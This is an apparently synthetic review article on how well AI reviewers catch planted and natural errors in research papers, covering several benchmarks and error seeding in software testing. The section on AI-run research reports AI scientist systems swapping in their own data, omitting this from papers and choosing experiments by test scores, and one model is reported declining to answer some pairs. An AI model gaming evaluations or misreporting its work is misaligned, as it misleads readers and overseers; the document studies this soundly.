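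In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalysed the data and found two errors. First, the bacterial counts were wrong because the software had labelled millions of human sequences as bacterial. Some of the bacterial genomes in the reference database contained stretches of human DNA, and the original team had not removed all the human sequences from the samples.

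The second error was in the normalisation, which gave each type of cancer distinctive values, even for microbes that the software had not detected. One microbe that helped to identify an adrenal cancer was a virus that infects shrimp. Its raw count was zero in almost every sample, but after normalisation its values distinguished the adrenal samples from the others.

The normalisation can make zeros informative about cancer type. Its first step adds 0.5 to each sequence count, divides by the sample's total in millions and takes the logarithm to base 2. A count of zero then becomes −1 in a sample with a total of one million and −3 in a sample with four million. If one type of cancer tends to have larger totals, a model can recognise it from microbes with counts of zero. Later adjustments for differences between laboratories can add similar patterns. Testing on held-out samples did not expose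 the problem, because the team had normalised all the samples together and the tags were in both the training and test data.

The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They reported that models trained on raw counts within each batch of samples did as well as models trained on normalised ones. They also removed human sequences more thoroughly, repeated the analysis with several methods, including that of Gihawi and colleagues, and still found differences between cancers. If this is right, tumours may carry distinctive microbes, but that wouldn't make the published shrimp-virus values meaningful. *Nature* retracted the original paper in June 2024. By then, according to Gihawi and colleagues, more than a dozen other studies had used the same data.

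A reviewer who read only the manuscript would have seen a plausible procedure and excellent scores on held-out samples. The scores might have made her suspicious, as might a list of the microbes the models relied on, if she knew where those microbes live. She would have needed both the raw and normalised counts to find the normalisation error. She could then have trained a model using only entries whose raw count was zero, and any accuracy above chance would have shown that the model was not detecting microbes. The mislabelled human sequences were harder to find, since she would have needed the patients' original sequences, which researchers must apply to use, and enough computing power to compare them with the human genome again.

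## Which planted errors do AI reviewers miss in a finished paper?

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote 13 short computer-science papers with one error in each and asked GPT-4 to check the claims. GPT-4 found seven of the errors, while eight other language models found none. An error counted as found if GPT-4 caught it in any of nine attempts, three with each of three prompts. It found five errors when given the whole paper and a plain request to check the claims, and all seven when given the paper a few sentences at a time. It also sometimes called a correct passage wrong.

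The six papers with undetected errors all stated a result without its full proof, so GPT-4 had no faulty step to find. One of the prompts contained a similar worked example, in which a paper claims that searching a sorted list of *m* numbers takes at least √m comparisons in the worst case, or 1,000 for a million numbers. A search that keeps halving the list needs only about log₂ m, or 20. A reviewer who knows this will see the error immediately, but nothing else in the paper contradicts the claim.

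AI reviewers in 2026 check whole papers and find far more errors, but they still tend to miss an error when the paper contains no evidence of it.

### Experiments, claims and equations

Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields and tested six language models, though they ran the two most expensive models on only 24 of the papers. The best results came from GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the Chicago Human+AI Lab. The program has the model read one passage at a time and check it against a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. The table compares this setup with GPT-5.5 reading the whole paper from a single prompt, and with the commercial service Reviewer3.

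| Kind of error | Example | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | GPT-5.5, single prompt | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Calling a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence | 85.2% | 67.0% | 35.4% |
| Claim | Saying that a higher error means better predictions | 83.3% | 67.0% | 28.1% |
| Reasoning | Leaving a case out of a proof | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Equation | Changing a plus to a minus | 47.3% | 45.8% | 18.8% |
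| All | | 71.6% | 59.8% | 26.5% |

Some of the misses were probably not real errors, since the hand check found only 33 of 40 planted errors valid. If the best system reported none of the invalid ones, it found about 87% of the valid ones.

Many of the experimental errors are visible in a single sentence, so the high rate for this category doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is good at judging experiments. The category covers reversed cause and effect, misread results, and p-hacking, which means trying different analyses or runs until one gives an impressive result. Anyone who knows what a p-value is can object to the example in the table without reading the rest of the paper.

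Weaker models didn't catch experimental errors more often than other types. Across all 74 papers, the four cheaper models in OpenAIReview caught 48.5% of experimental errors, 48.6% of claim errors and 54.4% of reasoning errors. The reasoning figures are less certain because only papers in mathematics and computational complexity contained proofs to alter. The reasoning figures in the table come from at most six papers.

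OpenAIReview's running summary helped it catch errors in prose but hardly helped with errors in equations. Nguyen and colleagues checked ten of the planted equation errors by hand and found that eight were valid, so invalid errors don't explain the low detection rate for equations.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the organisers of AAAI-26 tested the system behind their conference's AI reviews on 783 altered papers, each with one planted error. The system examines a paper in five stages, each for a different kind of problem, then criticises and revises its own review. It found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. Its detection rates were 76.4% for errors in technical correctness and 75.5% for errors in the evaluation of the method, the category closest to the flaws that reproducibility studies document.

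### Errors that require outside knowledge

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 180 errors in 15 machine-learning preprints, 45 each of four types. The table gives detection rates for some of the systems they tested. The long prompt is 978 lines of reviewing instructions, and the short prompt is one sentence asking for a referee report.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
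|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 60.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 28.9% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 0% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 28.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 4.4% | 1.7% |

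Skepthical is Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which checks calculations with software and must read the cited papers. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost nothing, so that training evidently didn't teach it to check papers.

The best systems found citation errors, in which a paper misreports what a cited work did or found, less often than any other kind. The paper might, for instance, reverse the cited work's conclusion. A reviewer can detect such an error only by reading the cited work or already knowing it. Zubeldia and colleagues judged that general knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, but only four of the 45 in a parallel set of astrophysics papers. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5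 found 58% of the citation errors in machine learning and 18% in astrophysics. Skepthical's rates were much closer, at 53% and 47%, presumably because it read the cited papers in both fields. Claude Code could also have downloaded them but never did, according to its records.

In the AAAI test, the hardest category was significance, which includes how a paper compares with earlier work. Although the system could search the web, its final reviews mentioned only 69 of the 154 significance errors (44.8%). The stage devoted to significance had identified 82. A system can lose correct criticisms when it condenses its findings into a readable review. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this loss by scoring the full list of comments before OpenAIReview merged any.

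Outdated baselines may be hard to detect too, since the reviewer has to know that something better exists.

### Severity and distance from the main claim

Detection rates mostly rose with severity in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, but Skepthical and the long-prompt versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code still found 57–73% of the subtle errors. The weakest systems, including OpenReviewer-8B, found less than 5% of even the blatant errors. The systems ranked in nearly the same order at every level of severity, so the weak systems' low scores don't come from ignoring trivial errors.

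*Beyond Imitation* instead measures an error's severity by its distance from a paper's main claims. A language model mapped which statements in a paper support which others, and distance is the number of steps from a statement to the nearest main claim. The researchers planted 1,164 contradictions at various distances in copies of 257 AI papers, one per copy. Review systems found a smaller share of the contradictions that were further from a main claim. Awkward editing may have made some contradictions easier to spot, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences.

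A paper's main claim can depend on a statement far from it. In the email paper, the sentence explaining how the team split its data is an implementation detail, several steps from the claim about accuracy, but if it describes leakage, that claim fails.

### Conclusions that don't follow

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) reported a much bleaker result in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They took 133 papers from AI and language-processing conferences and made up to three flawed copies of each. A flawed copy might present a correlation as a cause, add a conclusion that no experiment supported, or weaken a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. They also made four copies with harmless changes, such as switching between American and British spelling.

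The researchers then had AI reviewers write ordinary reviews of every version. A good reviewer should be more critical of the flawed copies, so the researchers measured how many comments in each review concerned soundness, how positive the review was and what score it gave. None of the AI reviewers' reviews changed significantly more in response to the flaws than to the harmless edits.

To check the method, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that mentioned every flaw and lowered its score, and the measures clearly detected the difference. But a reviewer that noticed one flaw in ten might hardly affect these averages, and one that replaced a minor criticism with the planted flaw might not affect them at all. The test therefore shows that the reviews didn't change reliably in response to the flaws, though some may have mentioned them. The models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, were also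 older than those in the 2026 tests.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) did test whether AI reviewers caught individual errors, again with older models. He planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and left evidence in the papers that contradicted each error. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for a normal review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, claims and figures.

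Pixtral and Qwen both did best on invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08. From the text alone, Pixtral found 67% of these and Qwen 28%. With the normal prompt, neither found any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the tables show it rising. A reviewer can recognise the bad p-value from one sentence but has to compare the trend with a table. Detection fell when the models also had the figures, and neither reliably checked a claim against a figure.

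### Missing information

An omission error leaves no false sentence for a reviewer to find. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions, but he doesn't say how many of the 100 planted errors were omissions, so we can't calculate their detection rate.

Some of the deletions are clearly serious. One removed a statistical transformation that the paper's meta-analysis required, and another removed the explanation of how the main outcome was calculated. A reader who tries to follow the analysis can tell that something is missing in both cases. But the paper still makes sense without the deleted statements about preregistration and unreported measures, so a reviewer has to know what such a paper should disclose in order to ask about them.

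Litvak connects this with AbsenceBench, a test in which language models receive a document and a copy with parts removed, and must identify what is missing. Models do badly at it even though they can compare the two versions, which a reviewer of a finished paper cannot do.

The other studies provide little evidence about omissions, partly because of how they score reviews. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, require the reviewer to quote the altered text, but deleting a whole sentence leaves no altered text to quote.

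AI reviewers might catch more errors if they are asked specific questions. Liu and Shah gave GPT-4 sections of 15 NeurIPS papers with questions from the conference's checklist for authors. In 119 cases where the authors had answered "yes", GPT-4 gave the right answer 86.6% of the time. The authors were right equally often, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done as well. However, GPT-4 disagreed with three quarters of the authors' wrong answers. If every question had only two possible answers, it caught about 12 of 16 wrong answers and mistakenly rejected about 12 of 103 right ones. That would be a good detection rate, but half of its objections would have been mistaken.

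### What can be compared

Some systems found fairly similar shares of the planted errors in different studies. GPT-5.5 on its own found 59.8% of Nguyen and colleagues' errors with a single prompt, 63.9% of Zubeldia and colleagues' machine-learning errors with the short prompt, and 66 or 71 of Litvak's 100 errors, depending on its reasoning setting. Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test and 30% in Litvak's. It reports only a few problems that it ranks as important, so it may have detected others but not reported them.

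The results by category are harder to reconcile. Equation errors were the hardest for GPT-5.5 to find in Nguyen and colleagues' test but among the easiest in the machine-learning papers used by Zubeldia and colleagues, where it found 91.1% with the long prompt. Differences between the tests may explain this. Nguyen and colleagues mostly altered single symbols or numbers, whereas a third of the mathematical errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test were blatant, such as adding quantities with incompatible units. Nguyen and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning mode and planted a median of 46 errors per paper, while Zubeldia and colleagues put only four in each altered copy.

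Similar labels can also describe different errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, reasoning errors are broken proofs. In Dycke and Gurevych's papers, the faulty reasoning lies between the results and the conclusions, so the lack of response to it doesn't contradict the 70% detection rate for broken proofs. Zubeldia and colleagues' "general issues" range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. A ten-point difference between two studies' categories therefore means little, even if both tested the same model.

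### Pooling several reviewers

AI reviewers differ somewhat in which errors they miss. When Nguyen and colleagues combined the findings of all six models in OpenAIReview, the detection rate rose from 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone to 83.3%. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of 100 errors, and adding two commercial services raised the total to 93. Refine.ink, a service that cost about $50 per paper, added more to the best model's findings than any other system did.

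Running the same model again was less useful. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors in the repeat runs, though he didn't vary the settings that control how random the answers are. In Liu and Shah's earlier tests, GPT-4 was less consistent, sometimes missing an error in one attempt and finding it in the next.

The models still miss many of the same errors. If the 11 systems in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a particular error would have been about one in 6,500. In fact, they all missed seven of the 100 errors. Another system of the same kind would probably not find many of those seven.

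Pooling also multiplies the number of comments to read. The 11 systems produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning produced about 51 per paper. Neither study measured how many false complaints pooling added along with the extra errors found.

### False alarms

A reviewer that is good at finding planted errors of one type may also raise many false alarms of that type. GPT-5.5 found 91.1% of the planted mathematical errors. But on Zubeldia and colleagues' clean machine-learning papers, 67% of the leading systems' complaints about mathematics were clearly false, compared with 3% of their complaints about general issues. Mathematical complaints made up half of all false positives.

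The long prompt raised detection for every model, but on machine-learning papers it also raised the false-positive rates of all three models tested on their own, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. Skepthical's false-positive rate was 4.0%. It uses software to check many possible errors before reporting them, but this may not explain the whole difference, because it also uses models from several companies.

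Users of a public OpenAIReview website voted against 283 comments, and a language model later sorted these by the likely reason. It classed 109 as false positives, 92 as trivial or as unreasonable requests for detail, and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. These figures don't measure the system's precision, because users voted on only 2.5% of all comments.

AI reviewers can also comment on figures they haven't seen. When Alharbi's models received only the text of papers, half of their reviews described figures anyway.

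### Leakage, contamination and selected seeds

None of these studies reports a detection rate for leakage, contamination or seed selection. A few of their planted errors involve such flaws, but the studies count them within broader categories.

Alharbi gives one example of leakage, in which the original paper says that the team trained and tested on separate data and the altered version says that it used the same data for both. The section on the experimental setup still describes separate data, so a reviewer can catch the error just by noticing the contradiction. Alharbi groups this example with many other kinds of reversed statements. Nguyen and colleagues' experimental category includes the planted statement in which a team admits to reporting its best seed.

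None of the studies has a category for contamination. Zubeldia and colleagues also left out missing controls and inadequate experiments because these often have no clear right answer, which excludes most disputes over weak baselines. Their 91.1% figure for numerical errors is relevant to misreported metrics, but only when the paper contains the numbers needed to find the mistake.

A team that picks its best seed is unlikely to disclose it. Litvak came closest to testing undisclosed selection by deleting the statements about preregistration and unreported measures, and none of the systems' reviews included a question about the missing statements.

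## Which design flaws do AI reviewers miss, and what helps them?

Many of the planted errors that AI reviewers find in finished papers contradict something else in the paper, such as a number in a table. Ebadian and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers can judge a flaw when no such contradiction reveals it. Their benchmark, Tampered ML, has 1,858 pairs of original and altered experiment plans, and the reviewer must choose the sounder plan in each pair.

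### How Tampered ML works

The plans come from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences selected for talks or special mention between 2024 and 2026. For each plan, a language model listed the facts of one important experiment, marking anything the paper left out as unspecified. It then wrote the plan from this list. Further model calls compared the list with the paper and the plan with the list.

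The model made the flawed copy by choosing a flaw and editing the plan to include it. Each edit changed less than 10% of the text. It had to alter the experiment that someone would actually run. It also had to differ from everything the paper's researchers had done, because papers often contain several versions of an experiment and an edit could accidentally match one. The team removed pairs that a group of models had already judged correctly, so scores are lower than they would be on an unfiltered set.

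The flaws fall into eight categories:

| Category | How it could look in the email study |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | The team tests the new classifier on this year's emails and the baseline on last year's |
| Blocked mechanism | The new classifier is designed to use earlier messages in a conversation, but every test email is a first message |
| Measurement mismatch | The claim is about finding complaints, but the metric is accuracy on all emails |
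| Unfair comparison | The team tries 50 configurations of the new classifier and five of the baseline |
| Degenerate comparison | The test emails are so easy that both classifiers get them all right |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The team uses a formula for independent cases, but most emails come from the same few senders |
| Circular evaluation | The new classifier's own answers serve as the correct labels |
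| Data leakage | Some test emails are also in the training data |

Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the flaws, unmet theoretical prerequisites 7.8% and leakage 2.8%. The other five categories share the remaining 69%.

### How often models choose the sound plan

A pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the sound plan in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer at least once on 7.8% of all pairs. Counting those pairs as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. Stronger models outperformed weaker ones in all eight categories, though the pattern is less clear among the strongest models.

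Opus 5's misses aren't all failures of judgement, because the human check suggests that only about 86% of the planted flaws are valid. If Opus 5 chose the original plan in every pair with an invalid flaw, it was right on 74% of the pairs with a valid one. If it never chose the original plan in the invalid pairs, it was right on 91% of the valid ones.

The human experts also found the comparison hard. Before they learned the flaw, they chose the sound plan in 123 of 210 pairs (59%), chose the flawed one in 73 and couldn't decide in 14. These figures don't measure how well people do on the benchmark, because the sample was weighted towards pairs that strong models had got wrong. The blind choices still help to show which flaws are valid. When experts had chosen the sound plan, they later called the flaw valid in 93% of cases, compared with 63% when they had chosen the flawed plan.

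Some models' choices depended heavily on which plan came first. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound plan in both orders for 43% of pairs, in only one order for 47%, and in neither for about 10%. A model that guessed would be right in exactly one order half the time, so Ebadian and colleagues checked whether the model was just lucky when it was right in only one order. They had another model compare the reasoning behind each correct choice with the description of the planted flaw.

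| Model | Pairs judged correctly in only one order | Share of those in which the correct answer's reasoning identified the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 (47%) | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 (30%) | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 (23%) | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 (14%) | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 (14%) | 86.4% |

To count as identifying the flaw, a model had to name the altered detail in its reasoning, say how it had changed and correctly explain why the change was harmful. So Opus 4.6 understood hundreds of flaws when it read the two plans in one order, but still chose the flawed plan when the order was reversed. Models were usually right when the sound plan came first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed plan first distorts how a model judges the sound one. Several models also reasoned for longer and reported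 less confidence when the sound plan came second, even if they chose correctly in both orders.

### Why a model chooses a flaw it has noticed

Ebadian and colleagues also read the models' reasoning in cases where the models chose the flawed plan. Often the model had noticed the problem and then excused it. The team describes seven patterns in this reasoning but does not count how often each occurs.

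In three of them, the model relies on a misleading sign of quality and may mistake detail or openness for rigour. One model noticed that the captions in a flawed plan leaked some information about the answers, but preferred that plan because it disclosed the leak, while the other plan didn't specify its procedure. Disclosing a flaw makes it easier to find but doesn't repair it. If the email team states that it tuned its classifier on the test set, the reported score is still too high.

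A model may also treat common practice as proof that a method is sound. One model chose a flawed plan partly because it followed the usual approach in visual reinforcement learning, where agents learn from images. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer, since flaws such as point adjustment and untuned baselines were also common practice. In the third pattern, the model repeats the justification given in the flawed plan.

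Other errors come from faulty reasoning. A model may criticise both plans without working out which criticism is decisive, or apply a sound principle where it doesn't apply. Some models contradicted themselves when the order of the plans changed. For example, one plan left failed cases out of a win rate, and a model called this a red flag in one order and a perfect solution in the other. Models also sometimes claim to remember the source paper, misquote it, and choose the flawed plan because it matches the misquotation.

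### Hints, critiques and more reasoning

If models often notice a flaw and then excuse it, a hint that something is wrong should help. Ebadian and colleagues tested several kinds of help on 896 pairs that at least one of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed.

Opus 4.7 and Gemini both improved when they were told that one plan contained a deliberate flaw and asked which one it was. Also naming the flaw's category, such as "data leakage", gave both models their largest further gain.

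In another version, the model received three separate critiques of each plan, with the problems sorted into critical, notable and minor, but no hint that anyone had altered the plan. The critiques also helped, Opus 4.7 more than Gemini. Opus 4.7 did best with the critiques and both hints together, while Gemini did not improve further once it knew the category.

Selection may explain part of the improvement over the ordinary prompt. The team chose pairs that these models had recently failed, and a model asked the same question again sometimes gets it right without help. Selection wouldn't explain why naming the category helped more than the general warning alone.

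Unlike the person who planted an error, someone reviewing a real paper doesn't know which category to ask about. The reviewer could ask about all eight categories in turn, much as the AAAI system examines papers in stages, but this would produce more false alarms. If each question led to a false objection to 10% of sound plans, and the mistakes were independent, asking all eight would lead to at least one false objection to about 57% of sound plans (1 − 0.9⁸).

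Letting models reason for longer helps them without hinting at the flaw. On 1,000 of the pairs, every model with an adjustable reasoning setting became more accurate with more reasoning, though the gains shrank at higher settings. The choice of model mattered more. With the least reasoning, Opus 5 matched or beat most other models at their best. Pooling several reviewers, which raised detection in finished papers, also requires no hint.

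### Judging one plan at a time

A real reviewer has one plan and no sound copy to compare it with. To approximate this, Ebadian and colleagues had models rate the soundness of each plan separately, from 0 to 100. They rated each plan three times and counted a pair as correct if the sound plan had the higher average, so guessing would score 50%.

Every model did worse when it rated the two plans separately than when it compared them directly, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Opus 4.6's score dropped the least, probably because separate ratings remove the effect of order that had hurt it so much. Success on a pair in one format only weakly predicted success in the other, and giving the model a marking scheme for each pair didn't close the gap.

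Even these lower figures overstate how well the models would screen out flawed plans. Suppose a model gives the sound plan 82 and the flawed one 80. The test counts this as correct, but the rating instructions define 70 to 89 as sound, so the model has approved the flawed plan.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of approval directly in *SoundnessBench*. They removed the results from 1,099 ICLR submissions and asked 12 models whether each remaining plan had high or low soundness. They planted no errors and took the labels from the conference's reviewers, who had given 458 of the papers low marks for soundness and 641 high marks. They left out papers with middling marks or too much disagreement between reviewers.

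The models judged each plan with an ordinary prompt, then with a strict one that told them to answer "low" unless the plan was clearly strong.

| Model | Ordinary prompt: low-soundness plans rejected | Ordinary prompt: high-soundness plans approved | Strict prompt: low-soundness plans rejected | Strict prompt: high-soundness plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100% | 0% |
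| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the plans they should have rejected. With the strict prompt, they approved only 19.9% of these plans but rejected almost two thirds of the good ones. On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling good plans from bad. The mean of their success rates at approving good plans and rejecting bad ones was 58.9% with the ordinary prompt and 58.2% with the strict one, where guessing would give 50%. Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 62.7% to 69.3%.

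If ten plans in 100 were unsound, the average model with the strict prompt would reject eight of them and 57 of the 90 sound ones. About 12% of its rejections would be right, compared with 10% if it rejected plans at random.

The labels are imperfect because the conference's reviewers saw the whole paper and may have objected to something that isn't in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models with the ordinary prompt still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound.

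When a test tells reviewers to find a planted error, they don't have to decide whether anything is wrong, which is a difficult part of reviewing. They can also report their strongest suspicion without worrying about rejecting good work. Detection rates from such tests are therefore probably higher than they would be in ordinary reviewing.

### Four pitfalls in AI-run research

Better judgement won't help a reviewer if the paper conceals what happened. Luo and colleagues looked for four pitfalls in two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. Each system had to build a classifier that accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule.

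The first pitfall was choosing convenient benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which had random names and ranged from easy to very hard. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best existing score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory instead took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of its selections.

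To test for leakage, the team flipped some of the test labels, which should have capped accuracy at 80%, or at 70% with more labels flipped. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. The code showed that it had replaced the supplied dataset with a subset or with data it had generated itself, rather than training on the test data. It sometimes left this out of its papers. A reviewer who suspected leakage from the score would have correctly noticed a problem but misidentified its cause.

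To test for metric misuse, the team gave the systems two equally valid metrics and arranged for one to give a lower score. Neither system consistently reported the higher-scoring one. The order of the instructions influenced which metrics Agent Laboratory reported. When one metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, but when the other came first, it reported both in 17 of 20.

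The systems did worst on the test for selecting experiments after the results were known. Both choose among several experiments by scoring them, and the scoring step has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments ranked from best to worst, then reversed the test scores but left the training and validation scores alone. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores in 49.0% of trials, up from none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

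The effect is the same as when a team publishes only its best seed, except that here the selection is part of the software.

### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which contained it. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team planted them. To plant leakage, for instance, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, and edited the logs to match. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

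| Pitfall | Paper alone: detection rate | Paper alone: false alarms on projects without it | With logs and code: detection rate | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Given only the paper, the model reported leakage more often in projects without it than in projects with it. Access to the logs and code helped most with leakage, since the code shows which data the program trained on. Logs matter more for selection, because they record the experiments that the paper leaves out.

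The model made these gains with instructions that named the pitfall and explained how to recognise it. This was at least as much help as models got in Tampered ML when they knew the flaw's category. Half of the projects had the pitfall, which is unlikely in practice. If one project in ten had leakage, a reviewer with these rates would correctly report about eight projects in every 100 and wrongly report about 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and stronger models might do considerably better.

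Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Reviewers could also run automated leakage detectors on the code.

### Does the code match the paper?

A reviewer who has the code can also check whether the researchers did what the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 naturally occurring discrepancies between papers and code, taken from user complaints on GitHub and published reproduction attempts. In one, the paper describes multiplying and shifting a network's internal values by two learned quantities, but the code first restricts both quantities to the range from 0 to 1, which limits what the network can do.

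In one study, 22 models were given each paper with its code and asked to list the discrepancies. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7%. Models most easily noticed steps that the paper described but the code lacked, and had the most trouble with important steps that were in the code but not the paper. A reviewer can use the paper as a checklist for the code, but checking the paper against the code is harder because code is full of details that no paper needs to mention, and the reviewer has to decide which ones matter. Detection also fell as the papers and code got longer.

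Most of what the leading models reported was correct. In a closer check of 20 papers, GPT-5 had a precision of 88.0% and a detection rate of 51.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 94.6% and 41.1%. These detection rates may be too high, because the tested models had themselves found most of the known discrepancies.

Models found some of the discrepancies without comparing the paper with the code. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper, the leading models still found about half as many natural discrepancies as they had with it. Code often comes with a summary of the paper, and a model may remember the paper from its training.

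In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a single model tends to take claims from the paper and look for them in the code, so it misses discrepancies that only the code reveals. They had several copies of GPT-5.4 check both from paper to code and from code to paper. This raised the detection rate from 58.7% to 75.0% but lowered precision from 91.5% to 74.2%. With 92 discrepancies to find, these percentages mean that the single model found 54 and raised five false alarms, while the several copies found 69 and raised 24.

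The false alarms had two main causes. When a paper described a step only in general terms, the model checking the code sometimes assumed a particular version of the step and reported a mismatch when the code used another. Models that started from the code also reported trivial details. Liu and colleagues give the example of code that stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, which a paper about shrinking networks must mention but a paper about a new network design may not need to. Their full system lets the models on each side question each other about vague descriptions, and filters out details that don't matter to the paper's contribution. It improved the detection rate by up to 22.8% and precision by up to 9.0% over the methods they compared it with.

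Comparing a paper with its code, however carefully, will not reveal a flaw that the two share. If the email paper says that the team tuned its classifier on the test set, and the code does that, the two match. The reviewer must recognise that the procedure is wrong, even though the team discloses it and other teams may use it too.

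## Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A reviewer that finds 60% of the planted errors in a test will find 60% of natural errors only if the two kinds are equally easy to find. Otherwise the test rate is too high or too low an estimate of the rate for natural errors, and you can't tell which from the test alone. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they began planting faults in programs to estimate how many natural ones remained.

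### Error seeding

Harlan Mills described the method, known as error seeding, in an IBM report of 1972. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, explains how it works. One member of a test team puts a known number of faults, *S*, into a program. The others then look for faults of any kind, and find *s* of the planted ones and *n* natural ones. If they find the same share of both kinds, the total number of natural faults is:

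N = n · S ÷ s

Suppose the team finds 70 of 100 planted faults and 35 natural ones. It found 70% of the planted faults, so the 35 are probably about 70% of the natural ones. The estimated total of natural faults is 50, which leaves 15 still in the program.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares using planted faults to estimate the number of natural ones with counting fish. Biologists tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake. Fishermen later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, so the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The tagged chub can't be used to estimate the number of trout unless trout are as easy to catch as chub. Planted faults are like the chub, and natural faults are like the trout. Biologists could tag and release trout instead, but testers can't hide a natural fault again after finding it, because they already know where it is.

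Pfleeger adds that testers don't know what the natural faults are like until they find them. Testers can copy faults from the records of similar projects, much as people who plant errors in machine-learning papers copy errors from reproducibility studies, but projects that look similar may have different faults.

A second method estimates the total number of faults without planting any. Two groups test the same program separately. Suppose the first finds 25 faults and the second finds 30, and 15 of these are the same. The first group found half of the second group's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which puts the total at about 50. But if the program also contained 50 faults that neither group could ever find, the estimate would still be 50. AI reviewers are a poor choice for this method because they tend to miss the same errors.

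### Artificial faults in programs

Software researchers now plant most of their faults automatically. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". Researchers call these copies mutants and use them to judge automated tests, assuming that tests which catch many mutants will also catch many real faults.

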